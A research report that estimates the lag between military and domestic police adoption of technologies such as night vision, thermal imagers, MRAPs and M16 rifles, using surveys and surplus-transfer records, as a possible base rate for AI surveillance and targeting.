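# How long military technologies take to reach domestic police, and whether the record can forecast AI

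## What it means for a military technology to reach the police

Police forces use many tools that armed forces used first or paid someone to develop, including tear gas, armored vehicles, night-vision goggles and cameras that film a whole city from the air. Knowing how many years pass between a capability's appearance in war and its use by police at home has some practical value now, because armed forces already use artificial intelligence to watch people and pick targets, and police departments buy related software. If past delays were fairly regular, legislators could estimate roughly how long they have to write rules, but if the delays varied widely, a confident figure for AI would be worth little.

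The two relevant uses of AI are surveillance and targeting. AI surveillance is software that can, with little human labor, identify, track or search for people or vehicles in sensor feeds and databases. AI targeting is software that selects or ranks people or places for action, such as a military strike or a police stop, arrest or raid. Most of the historical evidence comes from the United States, where the records are fullest.

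### How police differ from armed forces

Armed forces deal with external enemies, and police enforce the law at home. Kraska (2007), in *Militarization and Policing*, noted that scholars treat a clear line between the two as a defining feature of the modern state, and argued that the line has been fading in the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 kept American soldiers out of police work except in extreme circumstances, but by Kraska's account it has eroded since the early 1980s. The Act does not stop police departments from owning military equipment, and a ban on using soldiers domestically can even lead police to acquire it. In Germany, according to Guest's *Controversial but Effective*, federal law prohibits the use of the armed forces against civilians, so the country created its counter-terrorism unit, GSG-9, inside the police.

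Liberal democracies also authorize their agents to use force in different ways, as *Citizens, Suspects, and Enemies* (2020) points out. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant on sight, while a police officer faces a suspect who keeps legal rights. These differences affect equipment. Seaskate's *The Evolution and Development of Police Technology* (1998), a report for the US Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, describes a launcher that fires a net over an attacking or fleeing person. A private company had a version that met the military's rules of engagement, but police work under stricter rules, and the developers were still reworking the device to fit a standard launcher mounted under a gun. Time spent on such adaptation is part of any delay.

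Purchasing probably affects how long the transfer takes more than task or law does. A defense ministry can pay a company to develop a new technology and then order it for an entire service. Hardly any American police department can do that. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541 agencies. State and local governments spent $151.6 billion on police in 2023, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, updated May 2026). That is an average of less than $9 million per agency, and Seaskate found that almost all agencies spend most of their budgets on personnel. Each agency also tends to buy alone, to its own specifications, and few have anyone on staff who can judge a salesman's claims.

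In 1967 the science task force of a presidential crime commission wrote that industry had "limited incentive to conduct basic development for an uncertain and fragmented market" such as the police. A computer consultant whom Seaskate quotes noted that the country had only 17,000 police agencies, compared with 100,000 hospitals and 500,000 hotels. Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies, particularly those that make weapons. So police mostly buy technology that others have already paid to develop. Cars, radios and computers came from the commercial market. For more specialized needs, such as night vision or body armor, the armed forces have often paid first.

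Departments also do not choose technology in a very orderly way. *Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions with Policing Strategy* (Haskins and Chapman, 2018) summarizes a survey of more than 1,200 state and local agencies and reports that their decisions were often ad hoc and depended on what senior staff wanted, what the community demanded and what money was available. A department's overall strategy frequently played no part. We should therefore expect a lot of random variation in the lags, since a new chief or an unexpected grant can move a purchase by years.

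The police therefore do not adopt a technology on a single date. *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (Goodison 2022) counted 11,788 local departments, of which 46% had fewer than ten officers. The 684 departments with 100 or more officers employed 62% of all officers in these departments. The figures come from LEMAS, the Justice Department's recurring survey of police agencies, which began in 1987. Large departments also tend to buy earlier. The Haskins and Chapman article describes research that, by September 2014, had found license plate readers in use at 70% of large agencies and 20% of smaller ones.

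Measures of adoption differ depending on whether one counts departments or officers. Seaskate reports that two thirds of local departments used computers in 1993, but those departments employed 95% of all local officers. By Goodison's figures, the 45 largest departments, 0.4% of the total, employ 32% of officers, so a product could reach more than a quarter of local police while over 99% of departments had never bought it. The year of first use and the year of wide use therefore need to be measured separately.

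Police in other countries adopt technology in larger steps. The 43 police forces of England and Wales share one air service, which has 19 helicopters and four airplanes according to Guest, and a single purchase by that service would give them all access to a new aircraft. American figures for how fast a technology spreads would need adjusting before being applied to such a system.

### Equipment, software, tactics and organization

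Writers on the subject often call all of these militarization. Kraska defines police militarization as civilian police drawing increasingly on the military model, and divides it into material, cultural, organizational and operational dimensions. A slightly different division works better for dating, because Kraska's material dimension includes both equipment and software, which spread in different ways. His operational dimension corresponds roughly to tactics. Cultural change is real but can't be dated to a particular year.

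Military tactics can reach the police without any new equipment. After the United States occupied the Philippines at the end of the nineteenth century, its army fought guerrillas who were hard to tell from bystanders. Veterans of that campaign later ran American police departments. History News Network's *Yes, American Police Act Like Occupying Armies. They Literally Studied Their Tactics* draws on work by the sociologist Julian Go and traces mobile patrols and police communications to these veterans' experience. Scholars call this return of colonial methods the boomerang effect.

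Police have also adopted military forms of organization, on a different timeline from the equipment. Kraska's surveys covered police paramilitary units, usually known as SWAT teams, which model themselves on military special forces. By the late 1990s, about 89% of departments serving 50,000 people or more had one, nearly double the share in the mid-1980s. In towns of 25,000 to 50,000, the share rose from about 20% to about 80%. Deployments rose from some 3,000 a year in the early 1980s to an estimated 45,000, and more than 80% of them were drug raids. Departments could form these teams with rifles and vests that had been on the market for years, so the growth of the teams does not show when any technology reached the police, although it did create buyers for later technologies.

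This report covers equipment and software because their arrival can be dated from a purchase order, an inventory or a court record. Software deserves separate treatment. Haggerty and Ericson (1999), in *The Militarization of Policing in the Information Age*, complained that accounts of militarization had concentrated on military language and organization and had generally overlooked the armed forces' machines for visualization and computation. Such systems are also harder to see than an armored truck on a residential street, which newspapers will report. A department can run a database search for years before an outsider hears of it.

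Secrecy can obscure when police first used a technology, as it did with the Stingray, a device that imitates a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location. According to The Nation's *American Military Technology Has Come Home*, its makers developed it for overseas battlefields, and the first reports of police use came in 2011. Departments had signed nondisclosure agreements with the FBI and the manufacturer. In Baltimore, a detective refused to describe the equipment even when a judge threatened to hold him in contempt, and Sacramento police eventually admitted to having used Stingrays in more than 500 investigations without telling judges or prosecutors. Police therefore first used Stingrays no later than 2011, and possibly much earlier. The same uncertainty applies to most surveillance tools.

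### Where a technology begins

Guest calls the trade in off-the-shelf equipment between soldiers and police a "two-way street", so a lag between military and police use is meaningful only for technologies that moved from the military to the police. The mine-resistant trucks that American forces drove in Iraq and Afghanistan are a clear example. They were made for war and reached the police later, so the lag is the number of years between soldiers first using them in the field and a police department first using them.

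Other technologies were developed for both soldiers and police from the start. In 1994 the US Justice and Defense Departments agreed to jointly develop technologies for police and for soldiers on missions other than war. Staff from the National Institute of Justice and from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the program together. Seaskate lists concealed-weapon detection, sniper location and better body armor among the program's projects. Which customer gets such a product first depends on how soon each finishes testing and finds the money. The lag between military and police use may therefore be zero or negative, and even a positive lag is little evidence of how quickly technologies move from the military to the police.

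Other technologies began with civilians or police and reached soldiers later. Kevlar is one example, though it looks military at first. DuPont had produced the fabric to replace the steel belts in tires. Lester Shubin, a chemist at the National Institute of Justice, heard about it from an acquaintance at the US Army's Land Warfare Laboratory. He folded some up, had it shot at and saw the bullets bounce off. In 1972 the Institute sponsored a project in which the Army laboratory turned the fabric into light body armor for police. American soldiers received their own Kevlar vests and helmets in the 1980s, so the lag from military to police use is negative, even though an army laboratory developed the police armor.

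Only a technology made for war and used there first has a simple positive lag between military and police use, and journalism on the subject sometimes includes technologies that do not fit that description. Reason's *Federal Grants Brought the Equipment of the War on Terror Home* discusses license plate readers alongside armored vehicles as gear with a military origin, although the usual history of plate readers starts in a British police laboratory in the 1970s. The Nation describes the predictive policing program PredPol as a spillover from distant wars, citing a newspaper report that its designers first meant it for tracking insurgents and forecasting casualties in Iraq, with Pentagon money. That establishes the program's original purpose and funder but not that any soldier used it in the field, and without field use there is no year from which to start counting. These distinctions matter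 for AI because commercial companies built much of it for ordinary customers.

### How a technology travels

A channel is the route by which a technology reaches the police. The main ones are these:

- Surplus transfer: the armed forces hand over equipment they no longer need, in the United States chiefly through the 1033 program, which takes its name from a section of the 1997 defense authorization act.
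- Grants: the federal government gives a department money for new equipment, as when Pittsburgh's police bought a $250,000 armored personnel carrier with homeland security funds.
- Commercial sale: a manufacturer with a military product looks for police customers, who pay from their own budgets.
- Movement of people: engineers who worked on a military system start or join a company that offers police something similar.
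- Shared research: a government agency pays for work that it intends for soldiers and police alike.

A single technology can reach the police through several channels. The Stingray was a commercial product, but Reason reports that departments also bought it with homeland security grants. The channel also affects the timing. The armed forces give an item away only when they have finished with it, so a surplus transfer has to wait until a war ends or a replacement arrives, while a company can approach police chiefs as soon as it has something to sell.

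### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but eight of the builder's last ten kitchens took more than ten weeks. The base rate for running past ten weeks is eight in ten, and most people would plan on the past record instead of the promise. One can dispute whether those ten kitchens are the right reference class. Perhaps most of them were in old houses with bad wiring, and this house is new. Perhaps the list omits two kitchens that the builder abandoned halfway.

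Both complaints apply to military technology. A forecaster has to decide whether an armored truck belongs in the same class as a face-matching program. A list of the technologies police use today also leaves out those they never adopted, which makes the transfer from military to police look faster and more certain than it was.

Bieler (2016), in *Police militarization in the USA*, reviewed the American literature and found little agreement on what makes a department militarized and little empirical work on the consequences. Steidley and Ramey (2019), in *Police militarization in the United States*, could draw on decades of social science about trends in militarization and a long normative debate. Around the same time, several statistical studies tested whether surplus military equipment changes crime rates or police violence, and researchers then disputed whether the transfer records were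 good enough to tell. There are many histories of single technologies, but nobody appears to have published a distribution of the lags, though a short search could easily have missed one in a neighboring field such as the study of military innovation. This report therefore computes its estimates from individual cases, and they can be no more reliable than the dates used for those cases.

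## How a lag is measured, with night vision as the example

### Two lags and their end points

The first-use lag is the number of years from a technology's first use by armed forces in the field to its first documented operational use by a domestic police force. The spread lag starts on the same date and ends with the first survey that shows the technology in agencies employing at least a quarter of local police officers. Legislators can use the first-use lag to estimate when the earliest department might have a new tool, but the spread lag is a better guide to when the tool will no longer be rare. The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of one-half would give later dates.

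In these definitions, "in the field" excludes prototypes and laboratory trials, and "operational" excludes demonstrations and evaluations on the police side. The word "documented" is included because the records may be incomplete. An older purchase order could always turn up, which would make the police date earlier and shorten the lag.

A lag means very little without its start and end dates. Soldiers clearly had night vision before police did, and the dates are fairly well recorded, yet reasonable choices of start and end dates give lags that differ by decades.

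### How the devices work

The term "night vision" covers three kinds of device, the oldest of which needs its own lamp. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Scoping Out Night Vision* (1996), a buying guide for police departments, the first night-vision aids were sniper scopes that came into use during the Second World War and the Korean War. A lamp on or near the scope lit the target with infrared light, invisible to the naked eye, and the scope converted the reflection into a visible picture. But an enemy with a similar scope could also see the lamp.

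Image intensifiers amplify moonlight or starlight, so they don't normally need a lamp. Light enters through a lens and strikes a photocathode, a screen that gives off electrons when light hits it. The device multiplies those electrons and drives them into a phosphor screen, which glows green in the same pattern as the scene. The "starlight scopes" of the Vietnam War did this with three intensifiers in a row, which made them long and heavy. In the late 1960s engineers replaced the row with a microchannel plate, a disc of more than two million hollow glass channels. An electron that enters a channel hits the wall and knocks loose more electrons, which do the same, until several hundred come out at the other end. The plate made tubes small enough for goggles. A third generation, more sensitive to the near-infrared light that is plentiful at night, went on sale in the early 1980s.

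Thermal imagers, also known as forward-looking infrared or FLIR, detect heat instead of amplifying light. Everything gives off heat as infrared radiation, and the imager focuses it on thousands of tiny sensors that compare temperatures to a fraction of a degree. This produces a black-and-white picture of warm and cold objects. The imager works in total darkness and through most fog, but not through window glass, and it doesn't show faces in enough detail to identify anyone. Police in Dallas with an imager on the roof of a patrol car found a hit-and-run suspect's car on a residential street because its engine was still warm.

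The early thermal sensors worked only at extremely low temperatures, because their own heat would otherwise have swamped the faint signal. Each unit therefore needed a cryogenic cooler, and a system cost more than $100,000. *Local Police Departments 2000* (Hickman and Reaves 2003) reports that departments serving fewer than 2,500 people had average operating budgets of $195,000 in 2000. By the mid-1990s manufacturers had found resistive and ceramic materials that could sense heat at room temperature. These materials made the cooler unnecessary and brought prices down to roughly those of image intensifiers.

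### When soldiers first used them

The start date for infrared scopes is the Second World War, so 1945 at the latest. Image intensifiers are harder to date because they were developed several years before they were used. The National Institute of Justice dates the starlight scope's development to the early 1960s, but American infantry units in Vietnam did not receive it until 1966.

The Army Concept Team in Vietnam's *Use of Night Vision Devices by US Army Units in Vietnam* (1966) makes that later date unusually firm. In September 1965 the American command in Vietnam learned that limited numbers of night-vision devices would become available. Four major units received the first sets between mid-January and mid-February 1966. Each set contained 60 small rifle scopes, weighing just under six pounds each, and eight larger sights for heavier weapons. Officers from the evaluation team then accompanied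 the units on operations and interviewed 127 people, nearly all infantry. Survivors of one ambush patrol told them that without the scope they would never have seen a second enemy company following the first. This was plainly field use, so the lag for image intensifiers is measured from 1966.

The start date for thermal imaging is less certain. The National Institute of Justice says only that it was developed for the American military during the 1960s. The glossary of the Army's 1966 report has an entry for "Red Haze", a method of finding targets from the air by their heat, so American forces were evidently using airborne heat sensors by then. It is debatable whether those sensors count as the same technology as the cameras that police helicopters later carried, which showed a live, television-like picture. If they don't, the start date is later and the lag is shorter.

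### When police first used them

Police took an interest in image intensifiers almost immediately. *Night Vision Equipment for Police Use* (Parsons, 1967) explained both infrared viewers and intensifiers in the January 1967 *Police Research Bulletin*, less than a year after the first intensifiers reached Vietnam. The Army still classified its own scopes as confidential in 1966, so an ordinary department could hardly have bought that model then.

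By 1970 police could try night-vision equipment for themselves. In *Evaluation of Night-Vision Equipment for Law Enforcement Applications*, Quinn (1970) assessed scopes, all but one of military origin, using manufacturers' specifications, field trials, simulated tactical missions and sales demonstrations. Quinn concluded that they could already play an important part in fighting crime. A year later the anonymous *Evaluation Plan for Night Vision Devices as Aids to Police* (1971) set out measurements that a department could use to match devices to tasks. Neither document shows that police were using the equipment in operations. A department that was still planning its tests probably hadn't made the equipment routine, although another department may have.

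The earliest firm evidence that police owned night-vision equipment comes from a national survey sent out in June 1972. The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, then the Justice Department's agency for helping local police, paid for it. Eldreth, Bunten and Klaus (1977), in *LEAA Police Equipment Survey of 1972, Volume IV*, reported that 49% of the responding departments in the 50 largest cities had night-vision equipment, as did 30% of state police forces and 14% of departments in other cities with 50 or more officers. The most common item was a hand-held scope that did not fit a rifle. Most owners reported no problems with their equipment, which suggests that they had at least tried it.

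Half of the largest cities would not all have bought their scopes at once, so the first purchase must have come before the survey, perhaps by several years. The survey therefore gives the latest possible date for first use. The first-use lag for image intensifiers, measured from 1966, is at most six years, assuming that the hand-held scopes were mostly intensifiers like the ones Quinn had tested.

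A court case illustrates police use more vividly but is harder to date. *Infrared Light Sources in Police Surveillance* (Johnson, 1976) describes how the Illinois State Police photographed night snipers in the town of Cairo from a quarter of a mile away, clearly enough for the pictures to serve as evidence at a jury trial. The article appeared in February 1976, so the operation must have taken place earlier. The equipment also combined an infrared lamp with a special night scope, which makes it hard to classify as one kind of device.

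The National Institute of Justice wrote in March 1996 that law enforcement had used thermal imagers for "about 20 years", mostly on helicopters and light airplanes. That puts the first use around 1976, though the figure is rounded and could be off by a few years either way. *Night vision devices*, the Office of Justice Programs' list of publications in the Justice Department's library, fits that date reasonably well. It includes a 1974 report on a low-light viewing system for police helicopters and a 1976 article about police in New Zealand who searched for a body with an infrared camera from the air. Counting from 1966 to 1976, the lag is about ten years.

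### One technology, many lags

If night vision counts as a single technology, several of these dates could mark the start or end of the lag. The table shows the number of years from each of two possible starts to each of three possible ends. The last column uses a survey from 2000, which found image intensifiers in departments employing 26% of local officers.

| Start | To the 1970 police evaluation | To the 1972 survey | To the 2000 survey |
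|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, infrared sniper scopes in wartime use | 25 | 27 | 55 |
| 1966, starlight scopes reach combat units | 4 | 6 | 34 |

The lag can also be measured to a later date. Police Magazine (2007) reported that ten counties around Denver had bought four pairs of night-vision goggles to share for $35,000, giving some of the agencies access to such equipment for the first time. Counting from the Second World War, the lag for those agencies was at least 62 years.

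Most of the variation disappears if the start and end dates refer to the same device. Probably few of the scopes that police owned in 1972 were sniper scopes of the 1945 type, so counting from 1945 includes the time it took to invent something better as well as the time it took to reach the police. The 1970 evaluation should also be excluded, because it was a test. The remaining lags are at most six years to first use and at most 34 years to spread.

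How finely to divide a technology is a matter of judgment. *Night Vision Equipment* (Levine and Martin, 1992) listed third-generation intensifiers among the products that police could buy. These had been available only since the early 1980s, so if each generation counts as a new technology, the lag for this one was about a decade or less. Narrow definitions will often produce shorter lags, because a department that already owns a night scope has less to learn about its replacement. But a definition that is too broad could link almost any modern police tool to equipment used in some old war.

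Police sometimes also get a weaker version. In 1996, thermal imagers for law enforcement typically detected temperature differences of 0.2 degrees Celsius, while high-performance military systems could detect differences of less than 0.05 degrees. Each lag here ends when police first get the capability, even if their version is weaker. Police may have waited much longer for equipment as good as the army's, or never received it.

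### What the surveys can date

Measurements of the spread lag depend almost entirely on the Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) survey. The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran it in 1987, 1990, 1993, 1997, 1999, 2000 and 2003, and at longer intervals since. The survey covers staffing, pay, training, policies, vehicles, weapons and computers, but the equipment questions change between rounds.

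In 2000 the Bureau sent questionnaires to 3,132 state and local agencies, including every agency on its list with 100 or more officers. Statisticians grouped the smaller agencies by type, population served and number of officers, and drew a random sample from each group. They then weighted the answers so that a large department represented only itself, while each sampled local department with six officers or fewer also represented about 15 others of its size. Of the 2,019 local police departments surveyed, 1,975 replied, or almost 98%. When a department skipped a question, the statisticians filled in an estimate based on similar departments.

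This survey is good by most standards, and its results for large departments have very little sampling error, but they still depend on what someone at each department wrote on a form. In 2000 and 2003 the figures covered devices used "on a regular basis", so a scope left unused in a locker should not have counted, though departments may well have interpreted the phrase in different ways.

Hickman and Reaves reported the 2000 results for both devices under the heading "special technologies", and the Bureau of Justice Statistics published comparable figures for 2003.

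| Device in regular use | Departments, 2000 | Officers in those departments, 2000 | Departments, 2003 | Officers in those departments, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal imagers | 11% | 38% | 23% | 50% |
| Image intensifiers | 6% | 26% | 10% | 25% |

The officer columns are better read as the share of officers whose department could have brought the device to a scene. A department with 5,000 officers and one thermal imager on its helicopter adds all 5,000 to the total, so the 38% figure for 2000 does not mean that 38% of officers had an imager.

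The share of officers is usually higher than the share of departments, but not always. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics first asked about body-worn cameras, in 2013, 32% of departments had provided them to at least some patrol officers, but those departments employed only 24% of officers. Under the definition used here, body cameras had not quite spread by 2013. A threshold of a quarter of departments would reverse both results, because body cameras had passed it by 2013 and thermal imagers were still just short of it in 2003.

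Small changes in the officer share may not reflect a real change in use. For image intensifiers, it fell from 26% to 25% between the two surveys even as the share of departments rose. Departments serving a million or more people averaged 6,445 officers in 2000, about 1.5% of the national total, so a different answer from one of them could account for the drop. The growth in thermal imagers is too large to explain that way, and it came despite a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that police generally need a warrant to scan a home with one. Cheaper sensors probably helped, as did a federal drug-control program that gave local police free imagers and other equipment. Nearly 1,000 departments had taken part by February 2000, according to the Arizona Republic's *State, Local Police Seeing In The Dark* (2000).

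A survey can show that a technology had reached a certain level by a certain year, but not when it first did. By 2000, departments with thermal imagers employed well over a quarter of local officers, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics gave no figure for the imagers in its report on the 1997 survey. They could have passed the one-quarter threshold in the late 1990s, as prices fell, or much earlier. Police used thermal imagers most often on helicopters, and departments with helicopters employed 29% of all local officers in 1997. If nearly all of those departments had bought an imager, the technology would have passed the threshold while it still cost over $100,000 and most departments could not afford it.

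The uncertainty is greater for image intensifiers. Eldreth and colleagues did not report the share of officers whose departments had night vision in 1972, but their department counts and average department sizes allow a rough estimate. City and township departments had about 307,000 officers. If the departments with night vision were of average size for their category, they employed about 23% of those officers, just below the threshold. But one of the 50 largest cities, almost certainly New York, had 27% of the officers in its category. The national share is about 28% if New York's police had night vision and about 18% if they didn't.

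So the spread lag for image intensifiers could be six years or 34, depending largely on what one police department owned in 1972. The estimate is crude. Eldreth and colleagues asked about night-vision equipment of any kind, and about ownership instead of regular use, which should make their figures somewhat higher than LEMAS figures for the same year. Still, it shows how much a missing survey can matter. Large departments may have bought night scopes within a few years of the Army, and the officer share may then have hardly moved for a generation instead of climbing slowly toward a quarter.

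### Use that departments do not report

All of these dates depend on departments disclosing what they have. Trade magazines covered night vision openly, but for surveillance systems like the Stingray, researchers often depend on lawsuits, leaks and public records requests, any of which can come years after the first use.

Police radio offers another way to detect such use. For *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis*, Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 14 million transmissions in 34 American cities between July 2025 and July 2026. The recordings came from Broadcastify, a website that streams police channels, many of them picked up by volunteers with radio scanners. Software split each stream into clips at each silence, checked the clips for human speech and transcribed them. The result was over 100,000 hours of officers and dispatchers talking to each other,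 mostly without thinking about how they would sound to the public.

One of the team's tests concerned ShotSpotter, a commercial network of microphones that uses machine learning to recognize gunshots and locate them. Many departments do not report using it, but their officers mention it over the radio when an alert sends them somewhere. The researchers marked every day on which a city's transcripts contained the product's name. Detroit, Philadelphia and San Francisco had active contracts, while Chicago, Los Angeles and Saint Paul did not. The two groups were easy to tell apart on a chart, despite a few stray mentions in the cities without contracts.

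This is a promising check on self-reported surveys, but it was tested on only six cities, whose contract status was already known, and Trujillo and colleagues present it as an illustration. The method also suits ShotSpotter unusually well, because the product has a distinctive name and produces alerts that officers have to discuss. A detective who runs a face through a database has no reason to announce it over the radio. Many departments encrypt only certain channels, such as those of their SWAT teams, which are the units most likely to carry equipment of military origin. The absence of a technology from the recordings is therefore weak evidence that a department lacks it. The recordings also cannot reveal a first use before July 2025, although anyone who keeps recording could date the next technology to within weeks of its first mention.

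### The dates in standard form

Each later case has the same three dates: military field use, first police use and spread. "By" before a year means the event happened in that year or earlier. An earlier police date would shorten the lag, and an earlier military date would lengthen it. Infrared sniper scopes have no separate row because the police records do not clearly distinguish them from image intensifiers.

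| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image intensifiers | 1966 | By 1972 | At most 6 years | By 2000, possibly by 1972 | At most 34 years, possibly 6 |
| Thermal imaging | By 1966 | About 1976 | About 10 years | By 2000 | About 34 years or less |

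## Surplus equipment and federal grants: armored vehicles and rifles

In 1970, a police department that wanted a night scope had to find a seller. Since 1990, American departments have also been able to request equipment the Pentagon no longer needs, paying only for shipping and upkeep. Public records cover these transfers better than most other ways police acquire equipment, but departments must wait until the military is ready to give the equipment up. Federal grants avoid that wait because they pay for new equipment.

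### How surplus reaches a department

When a military unit no longer needs an item, it turns it in to the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles the Pentagon's supplies and disposals. *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026), an article in the agency's magazine, describes the 42-day cycle that follows. Other military units have first claim on the item for the first 14 days, but police and a few other favored groups, including firefighters and foreign governments, can already request it. If no unit wants the item, one of these groups gets it. Anything left over goes to other federal agencies, then to state and charitable recipients, and finally to public sale, according to the agency's *Then and Now* (2020).

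State and local departments apply through a coordinator appointed by the governor. Officers browse the stock online or at a depot and explain in writing who will use the item and how. If the coordinator approves, the request goes to the Defense Logistics Agency's Law Enforcement Support Office, where staff review each one by hand. The fullest account of this stage is *DOD Excess Property* (2017), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. At the time of the audit, a department could generally have no more than one of each type of small arm per officer, one Humvee for every three officers, and one mine-resistant vehicle in total. Officials told GAO that they rejected most unsuccessful requests because the item had already been awarded to someone else.

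Whether the department then owns the equipment depends on its type. Controlled property, such as rifles, night-vision goggles, aircraft and armored vehicles, has traditionally stayed on loan. The department must account for it every year and return it when it is no longer needed. Ordinary goods like office furniture and first-aid kits used to become the department's property after a year. Since October 2025 they have become its property immediately, except for certain Humvees. In March 2026 the agency also began transferring ownership of guns, starting with two that a Michigan sheriff's office already held.

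The paperwork seems to be a small part of the delay. GAO investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, built a website for it and obtained more than 100 controlled items, including night-vision goggles and simulated pipe bombs, which they valued at about $1.2 million. Federal applicants do not go through a state coordinator, so a fake town police department might have had a harder time. Still, the disposal cycle lasts six weeks, and the military may keep an item for decades before that.

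The Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs* list tanks, armed drones, explosives, military uniforms, body armor and Kevlar helmets among the equipment the program excludes. The agency also removes specific military technology, such as communications gear, from the aircraft and vehicles it releases.

By mid-2026 the program had transferred property that originally cost more than $8.4 billion, and more than 8,800 agencies had enrolled, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information*, whose inventory is current to June 30, 2026. About 6,300 agencies were participating in February 2025, according to the agency's FAQs. Departments hold about 40,000 small arms from the program, by Joy's count. The dollar figures are what the military first paid, often long ago, so they are a poor guide to what the equipment is worth now.

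Small arms make up less than 2% of all items transferred since the program began, and tactical vehicles less than 1%. These are shares of the number of items, so a sleeping bag counts the same as an armored truck. GAO found that between 2013 and 2015, state and local agencies received 257,216 controlled items that had cost the military $913 million.

### Counterdrug transfers, discounts and grants

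The federal government has disposed of military surplus since the end of the Second World War, and police could always apply for some of it alongside other public bodies. A dedicated police program came with the war on drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Surplus Equipment Disposal, Including the Law Enforcement 1033 Program* (2014) traces it to section 1208 of the defense authorization act for 1990 and 1991, which temporarily let the Pentagon give equipment to agencies for counterdrug work. Congress extended that authority several times, then made it permanent in section 1033 of the 1997 act and added counterterrorism to its purposes.

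Congress had meanwhile created a separate discount-purchase program, named after section 1122 of the 1994 defense authorization act. It lets state and local governments buy equipment through federal supply channels, originally for counterdrug work and now also for homeland security and emergencies. Because departments buy from suppliers, they do not have to wait for the Army to discard equipment.

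Much less is known about purchases through section 1122. According to the Center for International Policy (2025), researchers filed records requests with 125 jurisdictions and got usable data from 15.2% of them. They traced $126.87 million in purchases and estimated a national total in the upper hundreds of millions, a large extrapolation from so few jurisdictions. As a critic of the program told The Intercept (2025), the 1033 program at least has public data. A first police purchase through section 1122 could easily go unnoticed for years.

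Homeland security grants have been another source of money since 2003, when the Department of Homeland Security opened. This kind of funding paid for Pittsburgh's armored personnel carrier. A department with a grant can order a vehicle as soon as a manufacturer offers one, so during the Iraq war a police chief could get a new armored truck while the Army still needed all of its own.

Many of the armored trucks in news photographs are purpose-built police vehicles, such as the BearCat made by the American company Lenco. The truck that became a symbol of the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, was a commercial one. *Shedding Light* (MacNevin, 2016), an article for the Defense Logistics Agency, points out that Ferguson's own police had received only two Humvees, a generator and a flatbed trailer from the surplus program. The agency had an obvious interest in making that point, but the Congressional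 Research Service gives nearly the same list. A truck designed for police has no lag between military and police use to measure, and counting such trucks with surplus ones would overstate how common military vehicles are in police departments.

### Mine-resistant vehicles

Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, have V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. The American government ordered nearly 28,000 of them between 2007 and 2012, according to *DLA saves Army millions with Italy in-country MRAP demilitarization* (Joy, 2026). The lag to police use is measured here from 2007, when mass production for Iraq and Afghanistan began. Similar vehicles existed earlier in small numbers, and counting from those would make the lag longer.

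The date of the first police transfer is uncertain, but it was no later than 2013. In November 2013, The Verge's *Local police fight crime with 18-ton armored military vehicles* (2013) cited a count by the military newspaper Stars and Stripes of 165 vehicles with police and sheriff's departments, each worth around $500,000. Three months later, TheBlaze (2014) reported that 200 police requests had been filled and another 800 were pending. The Mercatus Center's *Breaking Down Department of Defense Grants to State and Local Law Enforcement* also shows MRAP transfers rising sharply from 2013. The first-use lag is therefore at most six years.

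That is very fast for surplus, because the military stopped needing the vehicles so soon. It had bought them in a hurry, with no long-term plan for keeping such an expensive fleet. American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, and police had the 165 vehicles within two years. If the war had gone on until 2020, the same vehicles would probably have arrived many years later, even if police had wanted them just as much.

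Older vehicles took much longer to reach police. Government Fleet, a trade magazine, describes two armored vehicles from the 1960s that the Pentagon gave to Bucks County, Pennsylvania, for hostage standoffs. They needed only paint and fresh batteries. If they came through the police program, which began in 1990, they were at least 20 years old when the county received them. The program gave police Vietnam-era grenade launchers until 1999.

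Vehicles of the same type become surplus at different times. In 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency was scrapping 88 MRAPs that had sat in an Army depot in Italy for more than 15 years. Police could not have requested those trucks until the Army declared them excess, and by then some police departments had owned MRAPs for over a decade.

MRAPs have probably not passed the one-quarter threshold for spread. Joy puts the number on loan to police in the hundreds, and the limit is one per agency, so fewer than 6% of the country's 17,541 state and local agencies have one on loan. Those agencies could still employ a quarter of all officers if most were big-city departments, but 76% of the agencies in the surplus program in 2016 had 50 or fewer full-time officers. If MRAPs haven't spread, they are a censored case, meaning we know only that their spread lag exceeds 19 years.

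### Military rifles

American troops were carrying the M16 rifle in Vietnam by the mid-1960s. The surplus program could not have supplied one to police before 1990, so the rifle took at least about 25 years to reach them by that route. The earliest transfers under the counterdrug law drew little attention. In MacNevin's account, news about the program stayed local until May 2009, when the Boston Globe reported that the city had acquired 200 M16s. The Globe then published a list of the guns the program had allocated to Massachusetts towns.

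The Boston report shows only that police had surplus M16s by 2009. Some departments very probably had them in the 1990s, and others may have bought the design long before that, since Colt, its manufacturer, has sold a semiautomatic version commercially since the 1960s. The lag between the military's first use of the rifle and that of the police could therefore be just a few years, with the surplus program later offering free rifles to departments that had not bought any.

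Demand for all kinds of surplus equipment grew when the recession that began in late 2007 cut police budgets. Transfers reached a record $502 million in the 2011 fiscal year, and a record number of agencies were using the program by the summer of 2014. Dollar totals are poor evidence of a surge in rifles, because rifles are cheap. One $500,000 MRAP adds as much as a thousand $500 items. In 2009, the Mercatus Center counted only $1.2 million in weapons and ammunition, compared with $12.9 million in communications equipment.

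Shipping dates give a slightly better idea. utdata's *LESO wrangling* (2026), a public data-cleaning project, summarizes the official inventory for December 31, 2025, which had 79,761 entries with a median shipping date of March 2012. A quarter dated from before June 2006 and another quarter from after February 2016. Most entries covered a single item, so the 40,000 or so small arms may account for about half the list. If the guns followed the same pattern as the rest of the list, thousands arrived before 2006, and the heaviest decade was roughly 2006 to 2016. But the list omits every gun that police have since returned.
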